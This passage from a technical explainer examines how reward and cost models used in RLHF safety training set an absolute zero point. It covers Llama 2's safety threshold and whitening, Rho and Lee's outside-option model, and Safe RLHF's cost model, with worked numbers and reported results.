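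The rule also creates a jump in the reward. Suppose a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9. Lowering its safety score from 0.16 to 0.14 cuts its reward from 0.9 to 0.14, a drop of 4 points on the raw scale. For a useless response, the jump can be in the wrong direction. With a helpfulness score of 0.05, the same change in safety score raises the reward from 0.05 to 0.14.

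### What whitening removes

After applying the rule, Meta whitened the raw scores to make training more stable and to balance them against the drift penalty.

Whitening subtracts the mean, which removes the absolute level that the threshold relied on. For example, whitening the scores of four unsafe responses, −1.8, −2.2, −3.0 and −4.6, gives 1.0, 0.7, −0.1 and −1.6, so two unsafe responses end up with positive rewards. This does no harm by itself, because a constant added to every reward cancels on average in reinforcement learning. The threshold still affects training through the gaps it creates between safe and unsafe responses.

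Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because it sets the size of those gaps relative to the drift penalty. Meta set β to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. At β = 0.01, a gap of one standard deviation would change the odds between two responses by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ at the theoretical optimum. Training stopped after 200 to 400 iterations, probably far short of that optimum.

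### Whether Llama 2's scores had an absolute meaning

The average scores from Llama 2's reward models agreed well with annotators' seven-point quality ratings. Meta concluded from this calibration test that the scores could measure the quality of a single response, even though it had trained the models on pairwise comparisons.

Zhao warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility and recommends checking calibration and downstream behaviour as well as ranking accuracy. Meta's test is one such check, and its result fits the earlier argument that shared weights can give scores a roughly common level across prompts, although the loss does not require one.

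This evidence is limited because average scores can rise steadily with quality even if many individual bad responses outscore good ones. A second training run might also have produced scores at a different level. Meta trained the safety model with both comparisons and an auxiliary loss that taught it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, so only the helpfulness results test what pairwise training achieves by itself.

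Meta also trained a safety model without the auxiliary loss. The table shows both models' ranking accuracy on different kinds of pairs. The last column shows how many unsafe responses scored below 0.5 (a raw score of zero).

| Training | Safe preferred to unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | All pairs | Unsafe responses below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without auxiliary loss | 93.0% | 56.0% | 59.5% | 63.7% | 73.0% |
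| With auxiliary loss | 94.3% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 64.5% | 90.4% |

The model without the auxiliary loss still scored 73% of unsafe responses below zero. Meta does not report how many safe responses also scored below zero, so this figure alone does not show how well zero separates the two groups. If half of all responses scored below zero, about 64% of those would have been unsafe, compared with 44% in a random sample, and a negative score would be a useful but unreliable sign that a response was unsafe.

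The missing figure also makes the rise to 90.4% hard to interpret, because subtracting a constant from every raw score would increase the share of unsafe responses below zero without separating them any better from safe ones. Such a shift cannot explain the gains in ranking accuracy, which depends only on differences between scores, but those gains are small.

The calibration test and this ablation show that the level of a reward model's scores can be informative in practice, but not that a developer can rely on it without labelled examples. Meta needed responses labelled safe or unsafe to measure the precision and recall of its threshold.

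### Letting annotators reject every response

Another way to set the zero point is to let annotators reject all the responses to a prompt. Rho and Lee (2025) build a reward model around this choice in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. They call it the outside option, a term from economics that can refer to a customer leaving a shop without buying anything. The discarded "Neither response is valid" labels in HelpSteer2-Preference record the same choice.

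In the model, each response has a true score sᵢ, and rejection has a score T(x), the standard that a response to prompt x has to meet. An annotator perceives every score with a random error and picks the option that seems best. Rho and Lee assume that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution. The difference between two such errors is logistic, so with two responses and no outside option the model is the same as Bradley–Terry. With the outside option, the probability of choosing response i is

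P(i) = e^sᵢ / (e^T(x) + Σ e^sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the responses shown. Dividing the top and bottom by e^T(x) and writing rᵢ for sᵢ − T(x) gives

P(i) = e^rᵢ / (1 + Σ e^rⱼ)

P(reject) = 1 / (1 + Σ e^rⱼ)

Rejection now has a score of zero on every prompt, and rᵢ is the log-odds of choosing response i over rejecting everything. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice:

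L = log(1 + Σ e^rⱼ) − rᵢ if the annotator chooses response i

L = log(1 + Σ e^rⱼ) if the annotator rejects all of them

The 1 inside the logarithm removes the shift invariance. If an annotator rejects both of the two highest-ranked lethal responses from the earlier table, the loss is 6.3 for Model 1, which scores them 6 and 5, and 0.02 for Model 2, which scores them −4 and −5. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both models.

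If the annotator rejects everything, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of response j is P(j), so training lowers all the scores. If the annotator chooses a response, the derivatives add up to −P(reject), so training raises the sum of the scores. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivatives always add up to zero.

The standard T(x) can differ between prompts. Rho and Lee expect annotators to be stricter about factual questions than creative ones. A positive score therefore means a response is good enough for its own prompt, not that it is better than a lower-scoring response to another prompt.

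### How the annotation task affects the zero

The zero also depends on how many responses annotators see together. Suppose half of all annotators would reject a certain response shown alone, so its score is 0. If they see it next to an exact copy, the same half should reject both, but two scores of 0 imply a rejection probability of only 1/3. To fit the actual choices, training would have to lower both scores to −0.69, although the response is no worse than before.

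The cause is the assumption that errors are independent, which fails when two responses share a flaw. Rho and Lee accept this assumption as an approximation but note that tasks with closely related options would need a more complex model. In best-of-N selection, all the candidates come from the same language model, so shared flaws are likely.

Changing how often rejections appear in the training data also moves the zero point. Rho and Lee show that resampling adds a constant to the scores. Suppose annotators reject both responses 10% of the time and choose each response 45% of the time. If a developer resamples the data so that each outcome makes up a third, every score falls by about 1.5, and a response that annotators choose 4.5 times as often as they reject both gets a score of zero.

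This is a problem for rare dangers, because a developer might want to include more examples of them in the data. The sampling rates determine the size of the shift, so the developer could add it back to the scores after training.

### A small test of the outside option

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human annotators. They trained Google's Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, to continue the openings of negative reviews in a positive tone. The classifier scored each continuation from −1 for certainly negative to 1 for certainly positive, and scores above zero counted as acceptable. To simulate annotators, Rho and Lee added Gumbel noise to the scores of two continuations and to the outside option's score of zero, then recorded the highest as the choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 such choices.

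The noise is large compared with the scores. Even when both continuations score −1, a simulated annotator rejects them only 58% of the time. The true gap between two responses never exceeds 2, so the experiment doesn't test how the method handles very bad responses.

A false acceptance is a selected continuation that had a positive reward-model score but was in fact negative. Under best-of-N selection, false acceptances rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, although the selected continuations improved on average.

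The increase comes from choosing the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose every candidate for a prompt is unacceptable, and the reward model has a 5% chance of mistakenly giving each one a positive score. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 5% with one sample, 19% with four and 81% with 32. A threshold that works for single responses is therefore too lenient for the best of many.

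To correct for this, Rho and Lee raise the threshold as the number of samples grows. They first use the reward model to find hard prompts, for which the language model rarely produces a positive score. F(τ) is the share of responses to these prompts that score at or below τ. The threshold for N samples satisfies

F(τ_N)^N = F(0)

The left side is the probability that all N responses score at or below τ_N. The equation sets this equal to the probability that a single response scores at or below zero. In the experiment, the system generated 16 continuations and returned the best one if it scored above the threshold of 0.599. Otherwise, it generated 16 more and returned the best of all 32 if that one scored above 0.748. If neither passed, the system could decline to answer.

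### The claimed 70% reduction

The table compares three ways of using the same reward model. The counts in each row add up to 2,000, although the paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts.

| Method | Good continuation accepted | Bad continuation accepted | Bad continuation rejected | Good continuation rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold of zero | 1,539 | 210 | 177 | 74 |
| Two rounds of 16, threshold of zero | 1,510 | 225 | 192 | 73 |
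| Two rounds of 16, raised thresholds | 1,053 | 63 | 336 | 548 |

The raised thresholds reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63, which is the 70% reduction that Rho and Lee report. But the system also accepted 486 fewer good continuations, about three for each false acceptance it avoided, so recall fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. The share of bad continuations among those accepted fell by about half, from 12.0% to 5.6%.

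The reduction came from raising the threshold. With a threshold of zero, the two-round method accepted slightly more bad continuations than ordinary best-of-32 selection. A developer could also raise the threshold on an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, using some responses labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Rho and Lee did not test this, so the experiment does not show how much the outside option contributes. The outside option's clearest advantage is that it provides the meaningful zero needed to calculate the thresholds.

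That method also depends on the reward model to identify hard prompts. If the model overrates bad responses to a certain kind of prompt, it will not classify those prompts as hard, and their scores will not influence the thresholds.

*ZeroPoint* (2026) suggests that the training examples may matter more than the fixed zero. It describes a model that picks the option that best fits a text, or none of them. Fixing the zero did not change which option the model picked. In the released version, most of the benefit came from training on examples where no option fits, and the fixed zero had only a small advantage over a learned rejection category.

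### The cost model in Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) labels the safety of each response separately instead of letting annotators reject a whole set. Annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

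The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. For a pair in which the first response is the more harmful one, the loss is

L = −log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁c₁) − log σ(s₂c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the two costs, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

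Dai and colleagues interpret the added terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. A harmful label then means the response is more harmful than the imaginary one. Annotators never need to see the imaginary response, because their labels already determine the result of each comparison. Each response has its own label, so showing an exact copy next to it would not change the zero, whereas it does with the outside option.

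If both responses in a pair are lethal and the cost model gives them costs of 5 and 4, the loss is 0.34. Costs of −4 and −5 have the same gap of 1, but the loss is 9.34, almost all of it from the two safety labels.

### How Safe RLHF uses the zero

In reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues maximise the average helpfulness reward while keeping the average cost below a limit:

average cost + d ≤ 0

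The developer chooses d, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. To enforce the limit, the algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below.

The zero affects training only through this adjustment, because for any fixed λ, adding a constant to all the costs leaves the best language model unchanged. The safety labels therefore help set how much harm counts overall, and the gaps between costs set how much one harmful response counts relative to another.

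Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but found this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same kind of cost model and defines a response as safe only if its cost is at most zero. Limiting the average cost is much weaker than limiting the cost of each response, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones.

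Suppose harmless responses have a cost of −5 and lethal ones a cost of 5. With d = 0, the language model could produce a lethal response half the time and still meet the limit. Allowing only 1% would require d = 4.9. If further training of the cost model then lowered the cost of harmless responses to −10, the same d would allow lethal responses 34% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also states that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

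### Results of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues applied the method to the language model Alpaca-7B in three successive rounds. In each round they collected new responses and trained new reward and cost models, and from the second round on they added prompts written to provoke harmful answers from the latest model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Annotators also rated the final model more helpful than the original.

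This is a large improvement, but it comes from the whole procedure, including the new data and provocative prompts, so it does not isolate the effect of the zero point. The evaluation also counts harmful responses without weighting them by severity, so the remaining 2.45% could be mild or lethal.

The cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The provocative prompts used from the second round on may have made classification harder. The model's ranking accuracy stayed between 74% and 76%.

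Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the cost model with the output of a safety classifier, which reduced harm much less than the cost model did. Comparisons between responses therefore seem to add useful information beyond what the safe-or-unsafe labels provide.

In the other, they gave the cost a fixed weight instead of adjusting λ, which removes the need for a zero point because any constant shift in the costs cancels. They tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100, with GPT-4 judging the results. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than Safe RLHF. This is the paper's closest test of whether a zero point helps. However, an adjustable weight also changes during training, which may help regardless of how the developer sets the target. A finer search between the fixed weights might also have narrowed the difference.

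### What a safe-or-unsafe label cannot measure

A binary label fixes the boundary but not how far beyond it a harmful response should lie. For a response labelled harmful, the added term in Safe RLHF is

L = −log σ(c)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the cost in place of the reward gap, so it saturates in the same way. Once the model scores a response as clearly harmful, training on that response's harmful label barely raises its cost further.

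When annotators disagree, the cost measures how certain the label is, just as the reward gap measures how certain a choice is. If 99% of annotators label C harmful and 99% label D harmful, these labels alone give both a cost of 4.6. The outside option has the same limitation. If annotators saw each response alone, and 99% rejected a dull poem and 99% rejected D, both would score −4.6.

Comparing C with D helps only a little. If 99% of annotators also judge D more harmful than C, the full loss is lowest when C has a cost of 3.9 and D a cost of 7.8. These costs equal the distances of C and D from A in the earlier example, because the imaginary boundary response takes the place of A.

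Safe RLHF can make the penalty for D as large as necessary by raising λ, but this raises the penalty for C in proportion. With λ = 100, the penalties are 780 for D and 390 for C, so training penalizes two scratched surfaces as much as one death. A language model trained this way may avoid the lethal answer but also withhold useful advice that carries a trivial risk.

Two unsafe responses have the same safety label, so the label cannot show which is worse. Meta's ablation is consistent with this limit. Adding safety labels improved ranking accuracy by 1.3 points on pairs of a safe and an unsafe response, but by only 0.4 points on pairs of two unsafe ones.

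With more detailed labels, such as the three severity levels of Ji and colleagues, a developer could add a second boundary at a cost of 100, between recoverable and lethal harm. The added loss would be −log σ(c − 100) for lethal responses and −log σ(100 − c) for all others. As with the earlier margin of 1,000 for lethal responses, saturation would no longer prevent a severe penalty, but the developer would have to choose the penalty's size.
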